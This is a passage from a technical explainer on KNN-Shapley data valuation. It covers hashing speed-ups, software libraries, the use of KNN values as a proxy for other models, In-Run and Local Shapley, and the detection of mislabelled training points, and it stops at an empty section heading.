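Truncation alone avoids only the sorting step. Finding the $K^*$ nearest points still requires measuring all $N$ distances, which often takes longer than sorting. Jia and colleagues therefore combine truncation with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups nearby points in advance so that a search has to check only a few groups.

The basic step projects every point onto a random line and cuts the line into segments of equal width $r$:

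$$h(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{w\cdot x + b}{r} \right\rfloor$$

Here $w$ is a random direction and $b$ a random shift. Two points that are close together usually fall in the same segment, and the chance of this, $f_h$, decreases as the distance between them grows. One line separates near points from far ones only weakly, so the program uses $m$ lines and puts two points in the same bucket only if they fall in the same segment on all $m$. It repeats this with new random lines to make several tables. For each validation point, the program measures distances only to the training points that share its bucket in at least one table.

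For example, suppose a near neighbour agrees with the validation point on a single line with probability 0.9, and a typical distant point does so with probability 0.5. With 20 lines per table, the near neighbour shares a bucket with the validation point with probability $0.9^{20}$, about 0.12, and the distant point with probability $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million. With 35 tables, the search finds the near neighbour 99% of the time. It also picks up about 33 of every million distant points, which it has to measure and discard.

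The search gets harder as the two probabilities approach each other. He, Kumar and Chang (2012), in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, proposed measuring this difficulty by relative contrast, the average distance to a random point divided by the average distance to the nearest one. For the K-th neighbour, the ratio is

$$C_K = \frac{D_{\text{mean}}}{D_K}$$

A contrast near 1 means that the neighbour is hardly closer than a random point. High dimension tends to lower the contrast, but doesn't determine it alone. In tests, colour histograms with 1,382 dimensions had a contrast of 3.19, while another set of image descriptors with only 384 dimensions had a contrast of 1.83. Almost all the entries in the histograms were zero, which made near and far points easier to tell apart. Hashing also had to examine fewer candidates for the histograms.

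Jia and colleagues extended the analysis of He and colleagues to $K^*$ neighbours. With distances scaled so that their mean is 1, they put the number of tables at roughly $N^{g}\log(K^*/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure and

$$g = \frac{\log f_h(1/C_{K^*})}{\log f_h(1)}$$

If $C_{K^*}$ is above 1, $g$ is below 1, so the search time grows more slowly than the training set. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, $g$ is 0.15.

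### How much time hashing saved

On the 2019 server, with K = 1 and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set to 0.1, hashing gave these average times per test point:

| Training set | Relative contrast | Exact, seconds | Hashing, seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet | 1.22 | 11.34 | 2.74 | 4.1 |
| 10 million Flickr photos | 1.35 | 203.43 | 44.13 | 4.6 |

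With K = 5, the speed-ups were similar. They are modest, given that the calculation leaves at most nine training points with non-zero values per test point. Hashing took 16 times as long on the Flickr set as on ImageNet, although the Flickr set is about ten times as large, so the times did not always grow more slowly than the data. The two sets have different features, so this comparison is only a rough test of the theory.

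Jia and colleagues also found that as they resampled larger training sets from MNIST, the contrast rose and the advantage of hashing grew. Resampling may explain part of this, because a large resampled set contains many copies of each image. The ten nearest neighbours can then all be copies of the same few images and lie very close to the validation point.

Hashing is less attractive when the permitted error is smaller, because it must find more neighbours, and the more distant ones have lower contrast. Jia and colleagues tested this with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which requires 100 neighbours. Two kinds of features computed from MNIST had contrasts of 1.57 and 1.48, and the photos of dogs and fish had 1.17. The photos required the most tables and the most candidates. To reach the permitted error, hashing had to find almost every true neighbour for the photos, but only about 70% for the MNIST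 features. When the contrast is high, a point that wrongly takes a neighbour's place tends to have a similar rank, so the error is small.

In a simulation with K = 1, the exponent $g$ stayed below 1 for errors of 0.01 and above, but exceeded 1 for an error of 0.001. When $g$ exceeds 1, the theory predicts that hashing is slower than sorting everything. Jia and colleagues recommend the exact algorithm by default and hashing only for a small K and a moderate error.

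### The correction to the hashing analysis

Wang and Jia later found that the theorem by He and colleagues, on which the 2019 analysis builds, holds only if all training points are equally far from every validation point. The proof treats the average chance of sharing a segment as equal to the chance at the average distance, but these generally differ because $f_h$ is not a straight line.

Their replacement uses the actual distances. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a validation point shares a segment with its $K^*$-th neighbour, let $p_2$ be the same chance for the next neighbour out, and let $c$ be the largest value of $\log p_1/\log p_2$ over all validation points. Ignoring logarithmic factors, building the tables takes $N^{1+c}$ operations and searching them takes $N^c$ per validation point. (The note says that a smaller $c$ makes the search harder, but its formulas imply the opposite.)

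Any comparison of hashing with sorting, which takes about $N$ operations per validation point, must include the time spent building the hash tables. Wang and Jia conclude that hashing saves time when validation points far outnumber training points. By their formula, the two methods take equal time at about $N^c$ validation points. Neighbours $K^*$ and $K^*+1$ are usually almost equally far away, so $c$ is close to 1 and $N^c$ is close to $N$, which is more validation points than most projects have.

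This analysis is probably too pessimistic for data valuation, because it requires the search to find all $K^*$ neighbours. Confusing neighbour 100 with neighbour 101 hardly changes the values, and in the 2019 tests a search that missed 30% of the neighbours was sometimes good enough.

Truncation works with any method of finding neighbours. One alternative to hashing is to search a graph that links nearby points, though relative contrast may be a poor guide to the speed of such searches. *A Note on Graph-Based Nearest Neighbor Search* (2020) points out that no one had shown that relative contrast explains the success of graph-based methods. It is safer to time a search index on the actual embeddings and compare its neighbours with the true ones for a few validation points.

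### Monte Carlo with a heap

Sampling random orders remains useful for variants of KNN without a fast exact method, such as a classifier whose data come from sellers with many points each. The improved Monte Carlo method from the previous section rescores the classifier only when a new point joins the K nearest so far. Jia and colleagues store those K points in a max-heap, a data structure that keeps the farthest of them at the top. Checking a new point then takes one comparison, and replacing the top point takes about $\log K$ steps. (The published pseudocode gives a point that doesn't enter the heap the same credit as the previous arrival. This must be a slip, since its credit should be zero.)

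Replacements soon become rare, because the $t$-th point is among the K nearest so far with probability $K/t$ when $t$ is at least K. With a million training points and K = 5, only about 66 arrivals in an order change the heap, so the program evaluates the utility about 66 times instead of a million.

The second improvement concerns the number of orders. The standard bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only the range of a point's possible credits. Bennett's inequality also uses their variance, and for most training points the variance is tiny. A point at rank $i$ beyond K gets no vote, and therefore no credit, in a share $q_i = (i-K)/i$ of the orders. For the K nearest points, Jia and colleagues set $q_i$ to zero. If credits lie between $-r$ and $r$, their variance is at most $(1-q_i^2)r^2$. The sufficient number of orders $T$ is then the solution of

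$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-T(1-q_i^2)\,H\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-q_i^2)\,r}\right)\right) = \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad H(u) = (1+u)\ln(1+u) - u$$

Each term bounds the probability that one point's estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The terms shrink so fast with rank that the first few dozen make up almost the whole sum. Adding a million distant points therefore hardly changes $T$.

For unweighted KNN with K = 5, $r$ is 1/5. With an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, Bennett's inequality gives about 4,600 orders, whether there are 1,000 training points or a million. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 8,500 orders for 1,000 points and 14,000 for a million. Jia and colleagues also offer a simpler approximation, $\frac{r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$, but it comes from a lower bound and gives 2,100 orders here, too few to satisfy the equation above.

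In their experiments, the number of orders needed fell at first as the training set grew, then levelled off. Bennett's inequality predicted the levelling-off but overestimated the number of orders needed. They recommend a simpler rule, which stops sampling when one more order changes the estimates by less than $\varepsilon/50$. This rule stopped sooner and still met the error limit.

The values shrink as the training set grows, so a constant number of orders doesn't preserve the ranking, as Lyu and Peng found with 3,000 orders. Sampling is also slow for unweighted KNN. With a million training points, 4,600 orders require 4.6 billion arrivals for each validation point, while the exact method requires one sort.

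### What the software returns

Two open-source Python libraries, shapiq and cleanlab, offer KNN-Shapley values, but they compute different things.

The KNN explainer in shapiq implements the exact 2019 recursion with the original utility. It sorts all the training points, doesn't truncate, and returns the values unscaled in the order of the training set. Each call handles one validation point and one class, so the user has to loop over the validation set and average the results. For data valuation, the class must be the validation point's true label. If it is the predicted class, the values measure how much each training point contributed to the model's prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. The printed output includes "estimated=True", although the values are exact.

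The reported time for shapiq is 0.18 seconds per call with 100,000 training points, so 1,000 validation points would take about three minutes. That test used only five input features, so embeddings with thousands of numbers would take longer. The library also has a linear-time explainer for threshold KNN, the variant by Wang and colleagues in which every training point within a fixed distance votes.

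Cleanlab, a library for finding problems in datasets, uses the truncated recursion. Its function `data_shapley_knn` takes labels and either features or a precomputed nearest-neighbour graph. It uses the training set as its own validation set, so any wrong label also distorts the values of other points scored against it.

The code sets $K^*$ equal to K, which is 10 by default. For each validation point, the recursion then reduces to

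$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{c_i - c_K}{K} \quad \text{for } i < K$$

and gives zero to every other point. This is the leave-one-out formula for a classifier with K − 1 neighbours, multiplied by $(K-1)/K$. The documentation describes the result as an approximate Shapley value, and the theorem does guarantee an error of at most $1/K$. But no exact value is larger than $1/K$ in size, so returning zero for every point would meet the same guarantee. The scores may still rank points usefully, because every training point also serves as a validation point and the average one appears in 10 neighbour lists.

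Finally, the function averages these numbers and returns $0.5 \times (\text{average} + 1)$, so a value of zero becomes 0.5. In a large dataset almost every score is extremely close to 0.5, although the documentation describes scores near 1 as highly valuable. For example, a mislabelled point among 10,000 scores 0.499955 if it appears in the first nine places of nine neighbour lists and has the only wrong label in each. Correctly labelled points in an area without errors score exactly 0.5, as does an isolated point that appears in no list. Users should rank the scores without rounding them, or recover the original scale by doubling each score and subtracting 1.

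The example in the documentation doesn't match the code. The example uses five points on a line with alternating labels and K = 4, and its printed scores are 0.55 and 0.525. If each point's neighbour list contains the other four points, the code gives 0.50 and 0.45. The exact recursion, starting from $c_K/K$ instead of zero, would give the printed scores.

Memory is another limit. The code creates a table with $N^2$ entries, although at most K − 1 entries in each row are non-zero. For 100,000 training points, the table takes 80 gigabytes, and dividing it by K creates a second table of the same size. Adding each row's non-zero entries to a running total of length $N$ would give the same scores. For a very large training set, it is therefore better to get neighbour lists from a search index and write the short recursion directly, with $K^*$ well above K and a starting value of $c_{K^*}/K^*$.

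## Using nearest-neighbour values to judge data for other models

Most people who compute KNN values plan to train some other model, such as a neural network. They use KNN as a proxy because computing Shapley values for the target model would take too many training runs. The recursion gives a training point's exact contribution to a KNN classifier, but the same point may affect the target model quite differently.

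### The procedure

Jia and colleagues outlined the method for deep neural networks in 2019. With a check added at the end, it has five steps:

1. Pass every training and validation point through a neural network and save the embeddings. Jia and colleagues use the numbers that enter the network's last layer.
2. Run KNN on the embeddings with several values of K, and compare its validation accuracy with the target model's.
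3. Choose the K that brings the two closest.
4. Compute the KNN-Shapley values.
5. Remove the lowest-valued 10% of training points, retrain the target model, and measure its accuracy on labelled examples that played no part in the valuation. Do the same after removing a random 10%, and again after removing the highest-valued 10%.

If the values also hold for the target model, its accuracy should fall most when the highest-valued points are removed from the training data and least when the lowest-valued points are removed. A neural network's accuracy varies between training runs, so each case needs several runs. Five runs per case make 15 in total, far fewer than a Monte Carlo estimate of the Shapley values needs.

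Steps 2 and 3 are more useful for testing the embedding than for tuning the values, because the choice of K usually has little effect on the ranking. If no K brings KNN near the target model's accuracy, the embedding probably lacks information that the target model uses. Equal accuracy is only weak evidence that KNN is a good proxy, since two classifiers can both be right 85% of the time and fail on different inputs. Comparing KNN's predictions with the target model's point by point is a stricter test and takes very little extra computation.

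Jia and colleagues compared KNN with logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the same deep features. On CIFAR-10, KNN was 80% to 83% accurate, depending on K, and logistic regression was 87% accurate. On ImageNet, KNN with K = 5 did slightly better, with 84% against 82%. They also computed Shapley values for both classifiers on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers described by four measurements, and the two sets of values were correlated. Neither test is demanding, because Iris is tiny and the classifiers in the accuracy comparison both lacked any information that the shared features leave out.

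### Tests on other models

A broader study followed in *Scalability vs. Utility* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. The researchers used KNN values to find bad labels, remove watermarks, shrink training sets, choose new data and adapt a model to a new kind of input. For images, they took embeddings from MobileNet, a small network trained on ImageNet. They compared the results with those from leave-one-out values and two Monte Carlo methods from Ghorbani and Zou, one that retrains the target model and one that replaces each retraining with a single gradient step.

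The adaptation test comes closest to the check in step 5. The researchers took 1,000 handwritten digits from one collection, valued them using 1,000 digits from another, and kept only those with positive values. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on what remained and tested it on 1,000 further digits from the second collection:

| Values used to select the training digits | Accuracy, MNIST to USPS | Accuracy, USPS to MNIST |
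|---|---|---|
| None (all 1,000 digits) | 31.70% | 23.35% |
| KNN-Shapley | 47.00% | 29.80% |
| Monte Carlo Shapley, target model | 44.90% | 29.55% |
| KNN leave-one-out | 37.40% | 24.50% |
| Leave-one-out, target model | 29.40% | 23.53% |

With 1,000 test digits, KNN-Shapley's small lead over the Monte Carlo values could be chance, but both clearly beat training on all the data. A harder test transferred from photographed house numbers to MNIST, with ResNet-18, a deeper image network, as the target model. Selecting data by KNN-Shapley raised its accuracy from 9.65% to 14.1%, but the classifier was still nearly useless, since guessing among ten digits gives 10%.

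KNN-Shapley also found more flipped labels than the other methods. When the researchers shrank a census dataset used to train a small neural network, the two Monte Carlo methods did slightly better than KNN-Shapley. To choose new data, they trained a random forest to predict a point's value from its features and added the candidates with the highest predictions. In tests on MNIST and on a larger set of photos, adding points chosen with KNN values improved accuracy faster than the alternatives.

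A data owner can watermark a training set by adding odd images with assigned labels, then recognise any model trained on it by how it classifies those images. In the watermark test, average KNN values did not separate these images from ordinary ones, so Jia, Wu and colleagues instead scored each training point by its highest value for any single validation point. An ordinary image usually lies close to at least one validation image of its class, while an abstract watermark image is far from all of them. This score found more of the watermarks than any other method they tried.

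Success on these tasks does not require accurate individual values. In an appendix, Jia, Wu and colleagues compared KNN-Shapley values with the Shapley values of a neural network with three hidden layers. They used 1,000 MNIST training images, some of them adversarial (slightly altered to fool a classifier), and 100 validation images, all adversarial. The rank correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.08. When they divided the training images into 100 groups by their values for the network and compared group averages, the correlation rose to 0.22. The method based on single gradient steps did worse, with correlations of 0.02 for individual images and zero for groups.

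This result probably understates the agreement, because the network's values were estimated from random subsets, and noise in those estimates lowers the correlation. The validation set was also unusual, since it consisted entirely of adversarial images. Even so, a correlation of 0.08 is far too low to justify paying individual contributors to a neural network by their KNN values. Finding bad labels requires much less agreement, because it depends mainly on whether the worst points rank near the bottom.

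### What the theorems cover

*Scalability vs. Utility* also contains theorems that favour Shapley values over leave-one-out values, but they don't address whether KNN is a good substitute for another model.

A measure of data value is order-preserving for two training points if the one with the higher value is also, on average, the better one to add to a future training set drawn at random. Jia, Wu and colleagues prove that, given a single validation point, KNN-Shapley has this property for all pairs with different values. For KNN leave-one-out, they prove it only when both points are among the K nearest to the validation point.

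This is slightly unfair to leave-one-out. The nearer of two points is at least as good an addition as the farther one if its label is right, and at least as bad if its label is wrong. Checking the possible cases shows that KNN leave-one-out never reverses this order either. Its main weakness is still that it gives every point beyond rank K a value of zero, which leaves most pairs tied.

Another result covers any stable learning algorithm, defined as one where deleting one of $n$ training points changes the loss on any input by at most $C/n$ for some constant $C$. For any two of $N$ training points, the differences in value then satisfy

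$$|\phi^{\text{LOO}}_i - \phi^{\text{LOO}}_j| \le \frac{C}{N-1}, \qquad |\phi_i - \phi_j| \le \frac{C\,(1+\ln(N-1))}{N-1}$$

With 1,000 points, the upper limit for Shapley values is about eight times as large. This could make it easier to tell good points from bad ones, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee larger differences between their values.

### What the embedding can hide

KNN can only use distinctions that the embedding preserves. Suppose a network trained on everyday photos places scans of two diseases close together. Correctly labelled scans of one disease will then lose value because they are near validation scans of the other, although a model trained on the scans could learn to tell the diseases apart. A low value may therefore reflect a fault in the embedding rather than in the data.

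Jia, Wu and colleagues tried embeddings from five image networks and found that the choice of network mattered much less than the choice between Shapley and leave-one-out values. But all five networks were trained on ImageNet, so their embeddings may share weaknesses. A better test would include an embedding trained on different data or for a different purpose.

They also require the embedding network to be trained on a different dataset from the one being valued. The Shapley value depends on how well each subset performs alone, but if the network learned its features from the full training set, even a subset of one point benefits from all the others. The resulting values leave out whatever a point contributed to the features.

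Breaking this rule doesn't always ruin the ranking. In one test, Jia, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding network on the same 95,000 photos they later valued. ResNet-18 kept its accuracy after they removed the 40% of photos with the lowest values.

Wrong labels make the problem more serious, because a network that trains on them for long enough can memorise them. Suppose one of 1,000 training photos shows a dog but is labelled "fish", and K = 5. In an embedding that places it with other dogs, it might be the tenth-nearest training photo to a validation photo of a dog. If 90% of the more distant labels, weighted as in the explicit formula, match the validation photo's label, the mislabelled photo's value for that validation photo is about −0.09. A network that has memorised the wrong label may place the photo among the fish instead. If it is then tenth-nearest to a validation photo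 of a fish, under the same conditions, its label matches and its value is about +0.01, so the mislabelled photo looks useful.

A network trained on other data avoids this. Splitting the training set and embedding each part with a network trained on the rest is harder, because distances between embeddings from different networks have no clear meaning.

Even with a perfect embedding, KNN and other models learn differently. For example, an extreme point far from every validation point gets a KNN value close to zero, but it may strongly affect a logistic regression classifier.

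### Records that feed several training points

A program often builds the training set from several tables. It might join product reviews to a table of products, drop incomplete rows and turn the text into numbers. An error in one product record then affects every review of that product, so an engineer needs a value for the record itself.

Adding up the values of the training points that depend on a source record gives the wrong value for that record. Suppose K = 1 and each training row joins one of two reviews with the record of the product they both describe. Both rows have the right label for the only validation point, so each gets a KNN-Shapley value of 1/2. If we credit each row's value to both its review and the product record, the credits add up to 2, although the utility is 1. In the correct game, the three source records are the players, and a row exists only when both its review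 and the product record are present. The product record then gets 2/3 and each review gets 1/6.

*Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) presents DataScope, a system that computes Shapley values for the source records fed into a pipeline. DataScope tracks which source records each training point depends on and expresses this as a logical formula. A point produced by a join requires all the records involved, while a point produced by a union requires only one of them. The utility of a subset of source records is the score of a KNN classifier built from the training points whose formulas are true for that subset.

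The computation again counts subsets instead of listing them. DataScope represents the subsets as a decision diagram, a graph that branches on whether each source record is present and adds up numbers along the way. Branches that lead to the same situation can share the rest of the graph, so the program can count many subsets together. This counting problem is #P-complete for arbitrary formulas, but Karlaš and colleagues prove that it takes polynomial time for many common types of pipeline.

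DataScope replaces the pipeline's final model with KNN, so the objections to the proxy still apply. It also has to simplify some real pipelines. For example, rescaling a column by its average depends on every row present, so an exact calculation would have to repeat it for each subset. In tests, DataScope was up to 10,000 times faster than Monte Carlo methods and found harmful records about as well, often better.

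### Following a single training run

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object that a proxy measures contributions to "a different learning process". Their alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, computes values for the target model while it trains.

A neural network learns in many small steps. At step $t$, the program takes a batch of training points, $B_t$, and moves the network's weights $w_t$ in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. For any subset $S$ of the batch, the utility is the drop in validation loss if only the points in $S$ had contributed to this step:

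$$U_t(S) = \ell(w_t, z_{\text{val}}) - \ell\Big(w_t - \eta_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(w_t,z),\; z_{\text{val}}\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\nabla\ell$ its gradient, and $\eta_t$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Because the step is small, the drop is close to a sum with one term per training point. The Shapley value of a sum is easy to find, since each point simply gets its own term. Additivity then allows the program to add the values from all the steps. If $G_t(z)$ stands for the gradient of the loss on point $z$ at step $t$, the result is

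$$\phi_z \approx \sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\big[\,G_t(z)\cdot G_t(z_{\text{val}})\,\big]$$

A training point gains value whenever learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also reduces the validation loss. (The published formulas have the opposite sign, but the experiments treat positive values as helpful.)

A more accurate version also includes the curvature of the loss, which accounts for overlap between points in the same batch, so identical copies in a batch reduce one another's values. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the simple version approximated the change in loss at each step to within 10%, and the version with curvature to within 4%.

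The method is fast because it never builds a separate gradient for each training point. In a linear layer, a point's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input $a$ and the error signal $g$ at its output, which ordinary training already computes. The dot product of two such gradients is $(a_1\cdot a_2)(g_1\cdot g_2)$, which takes only two short calculations. The simple version therefore takes about as long as normal training, and the version with curvature takes about twice as long. Building every gradient would be more than 30 times slower than either.

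The researchers trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from the Pile, a large public collection. About 16% of the texts had negative values. When the researchers removed these texts and retrained the model, it reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Some of the removed texts were clearly low quality, while others may only have differed in subject from the validation set.

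In-Run values also show how the value of data changes during training, which KNN on a fixed embedding cannot do. For a validation text about mathematics, general web pages had positive values in the first few steps, when the model was learning basic English. Their values soon became negative and then settled near zero.

These values still don't predict what would happen if someone deleted a point and retrained. The weights at each step come from the full run, so the calculation omits how using a point at one step affects later ones. The fast calculation works for plain gradient descent but not directly for Adam, a more common training algorithm, so Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest plain gradient descent as a proxy. The validation set must also exist before training starts, which *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) identifies as a key limitation, although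 saving copies of the model during training allows an approximate calculation later.

### Retraining on small neighbourhoods

In *Local Shapley*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the original definition, in which the target model is retrained on subsets, but draw the subsets for each validation point only from training points likely to affect its prediction. These points form the support set, and every other training point gets a value of zero for that validation point. The structure of the target model determines the support set. For a decision tree, it contains the training points that follow the same path as the validation point almost to the end. For a graph neural network, which classifies linked items by passing information along the links, it contains the training items within two links of the validation item.

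Many subsets recur across training points and validation points. The algorithm trains the model once on each distinct subset that it samples, then reuses the result wherever that subset is needed. Compared with ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, this saved a great deal of work:

| Target model | Training points | Model trainings, Monte Carlo | Model trainings, Local Shapley | Time, Monte Carlo | Time, Local Shapley |
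|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted KNN | 1,000 | 1,126 million | 0.9 million | 59 hours | 1.5 minutes |
| Decision tree | 105 | 2.8 million | 0.2 million | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Support vector machine | 398 | 81.7 million | 0.4 million | 28 hours | 4 minutes |
| Graph neural network | 1,708 | 28.2 million | 1.7 million | 56 hours | 2 hours |

The correlation with the unrestricted Shapley values ranged from 0.84 for weighted KNN to 0.52 for the graph network. The last row also shows that the method is too computationally demanding for large models. Even with a graph network of only two layers, valuing 1,708 points required 1.7 million training runs on a machine with eight GPUs.

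Yang and colleagues used this graph network, which sorts scientific papers by topic, to compare Local Shapley with In-Run Data Shapley. In-Run took two to four minutes, but its values had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the unrestricted values. This comparison favours Local Shapley because In-Run defines utility differently. Selecting training data is a fairer test. A network trained on the 5% of papers with the highest Local Shapley values was right 79% of the time, compared with 38% for one trained on the top 5% by In-Run values. Yang and colleagues suggest that the points that help most during a full training run may not form a good training set on their own.

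Choosing the graph network's support sets by similarity of content instead of by links lowered the correlation to about 0.1. Two papers may use similar words without being linked, and the network learns mostly from the links. A KNN proxy based only on the papers' words would have the same problem. An embedding from the trained graph network would reflect the links, but that network would already have learned from the data being valued.

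Here too, more accurate values do not necessarily give a more useful ranking. For weighted KNN, values computed with support sets of 3 points had a correlation of 0.62 with the unrestricted values, compared with 0.90 for sets of 20 points. But training on the top 10% of points gave an accuracy of 72% with sets of 3 and 71% with sets of 20.

### Language models

A language model has no built-in nearest-neighbour step, so researchers have to decide what counts as a neighbour and what counts as a label. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses KNN-LM, which runs a collection of text through the language model once and stores each token as a label, with the model's internal representation of the preceding text as its embedding. When the model generates a token, KNN-Shapley can give credit to stored tokens that match it and followed similar text. This helps trace an answer to passages in its source, but it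 doesn't measure how much training on a passage would improve the model.

FreeShap stays closer to the target model. As *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes it, the method measures the similarity of two examples by comparing how the model's outputs for each would respond to small changes in its parameters. It then uses kernel regression, which predicts from these similarities, to estimate how the model would perform after training on a given subset. This avoids retraining the network, but FreeShap has no equivalent of the KNN recursion, so it still has to score many subsets.

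*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) uses nearest neighbours only to decide which examples to compare. It values records from HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF, two datasets that developers use to train language models on human judgements of their answers. For each record, the method finds the most similar other records by their embeddings. It then measures whether a neighbour helps by testing the target model on the record with and without that neighbour as an example in the prompt. But an example in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect there may differ from its effect in training.

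## Finding mislabelled and noisy training points

A mislabelled training point gets a low value because it takes votes from neighbours that would have voted correctly. The explicit formula for the original utility shows the size of the effect. For each validation point, a training point's own label affects its value only through the term $c_i/\max(i,K)$, where $i$ is its distance rank. If someone changes the label from class A to class B, the point's average value over $M$ validation points changes by

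$$\Delta\phi = \frac{1}{M}\left[\,\sum_{v\in B}\frac{1}{\max(i_v,K)} - \sum_{v\in A}\frac{1}{\max(i_v,K)}\right]$$

Here $i_v$ is the training point's rank from validation point $v$, and the sums run over the validation points of each class.

Suppose K = 5 and there are four validation photos, two of dogs and two of fish. A training photo of a dog is 10th nearest to both dogs and 500th nearest to both fish. Labelling it "fish" loses 1/10 for each dog and gains 1/500 for each fish, which lowers its value by 0.049 when averaged over the four photos. A mislabelled dog photo is hard to find if it is far from every validation dog, or about equally close to dogs and fish, because its value drops much less.

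Noise in the inputs moves a point without changing its label. If the point lands among examples of another class, it does the same harm as a wrong label. More often it lands far from all the other points. It then ranks among the farthest training points from every validation point, and its value is close to zero, so it stands out only if most good points have clearly positive values. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of fault on 13 datasets, and wrong labels were easier to find than noisy inputs on every one.

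### The procedure

To clean a dataset, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Compute the values with a carefully checked validation set, using an embedding from a network that never trained on the labels in question.
2. Sort the training points from lowest to highest value within each class.
3. Inspect them from the bottom. Next to each one, look at the validation points that give it its most negative values. Sometimes the validation label is the one that is wrong.
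4. Correct the label if the right one is clear, drop the example if its input is unusable, and keep it if the label turns out to be right.
5. Recompute the values, retrain the target model and test it on examples that played no part in the valuation.

Step 5 can wait until after a batch of corrections. For a given validation point, correcting the label of a training point at rank $l$ beyond K changes the value of each nearer point by only $1/(l(l-1))$, or about 0.0004 at rank 50. Inspection can stop when checking low-valued points no longer reveals many errors, but deleting points without inspecting them requires a firmer cut-off.

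### The standard test

Nobody knows all the wrong labels in a real dataset, so researchers create some by flipping a random 10% of the training labels. They then compute each point's value and check how many of the flipped points rank near the bottom.

One measure of success is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged points that are mislabelled) and recall (the share of mislabelled points that the method flags). If 10% of the labels are wrong and the method flags the 10% of points with the lowest values, precision and recall are equal, and F1 is the share of mislabelled points found. Random guessing then scores 0.10.

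By that standard, Wang and Jia's results range from excellent to poor. With the original utility and K = 5, F1 was 0.86 on MNIST, 0.775 on Fraud, 0.64 on 2DPlanes, 0.475 on Wind, 0.23 on Creditcard and 0.18 on both CIFAR-10 and Click. If 200 of 2,000 labels were wrong, inspecting the 200 lowest-valued points would find 172 errors at the MNIST rate and 36 at the CIFAR-10 rate, while inspecting 200 points at random would find about 20. Flagging all 2,000 points would also give an F1 of 0.18.

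AUROC, the chance that a random bad point ranks below a random good one, needs no cut-off. But a high AUROC can be falsely reassuring when errors are rare. For the Wind dataset, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.896, while in Wang and Jia's test, an inspector who checked only the lowest-ranked 10% of points would have missed more than half of the errors.

The CIFAR-10 results differ by more than the choice of measure can explain. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.991, which requires an F1 of at least 0.71 when 10% of labels are wrong. They used 50,000 photos, whereas Wang and Jia's scores are consistent with about 2,000. In a larger collection, a photo's nearest neighbours resemble it more closely and more of them belong to its own class. The embeddings may also have differed. A result for a named dataset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of training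 points and the embedding.

### Sampling noise and retraining

KNN values have done far better in this test than values from retraining another model. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on nine two-class datasets of 2,000 points each. For the second approach they used logistic regression, and trained 10,000 models per dataset to estimate Shapley and Banzhaf values. The AUROCs for flipped labels were:

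| Method | Lowest of nine datasets | Highest of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley | 0.568 | 0.967 |
| Shapley, logistic regression | 0.469 | 0.552 |
| Banzhaf, logistic regression | 0.473 | 0.604 |
| Leave-one-out, logistic regression | 0.456 | 0.538 |

KNN-Shapley had the highest score of the four on every dataset, and the other three were close to guessing.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor Shapley results to inefficient sampling and to randomness in retraining. The sampling budget of 10,000 models was small, covering only five random orders of the 2,000 training points, since each order takes 2,000 models. With 200 validation points, accuracy changes in steps of 0.005, so a point's estimated value, averaged over five orders, changes in steps of 0.001. That step is at least twice the average Shapley value, so most of the ranking must have been noise.

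Sampling noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because leave-one-out values need no sampling and did no better. Deleting one of 2,000 points rarely changes any of a logistic regression's 200 predictions, whereas every wrong vote lowers the KNN utility. The experiment changed the model and its scoring as well as the method of computing the values, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap came from noise. Measuring that would require comparing exact and sampled values for the same model.

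Lyu and Peng compare exact values with Monte Carlo estimates that take little compute in their work on weighted KNN regression. In the abstract of an earlier version, which Lyu (2026) wrote alone, the two are described as statistically equivalent for finding mislabelled points, with mean AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.965. The later version has the same figures for K = 3, and 0.959 and 0.960 for K = 5.

In this test, Lyu and Peng shifted the targets of 15 out of 150 training points by three standard deviations, on eight datasets. They used only 200 random orders per validation point, but the difference from the exact values was well within the 0.02 margin they had set as negligible. The claim of equivalence therefore stands, although the task was to find shifted numbers, not wrong class labels.

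A second test, with 8,000 training points and 100 validation points, shows how much noise the detection can tolerate. Lyu and Peng gave each sampler no more time than the exact algorithm takes. One sampler, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear regression to the scores of random subsets.

| Method | Rank correlation with exact values | AUROC for shifted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.963 |
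| Random orders | 0.789 | 0.962 |
| Owen sampling | 0.841 | 0.958 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.103 | 0.655 |

Detection was hardly worse when the approximate values had a correlation of about 0.8 with the exact ones, but it nearly failed when the ranking was almost random. Close approximations are therefore good enough for finding bad points. For unweighted KNN, the exact values also take the least computation, so the choice between exact and approximate values matters mainly for weighted votes and other models.

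### Do weighted votes find more errors?

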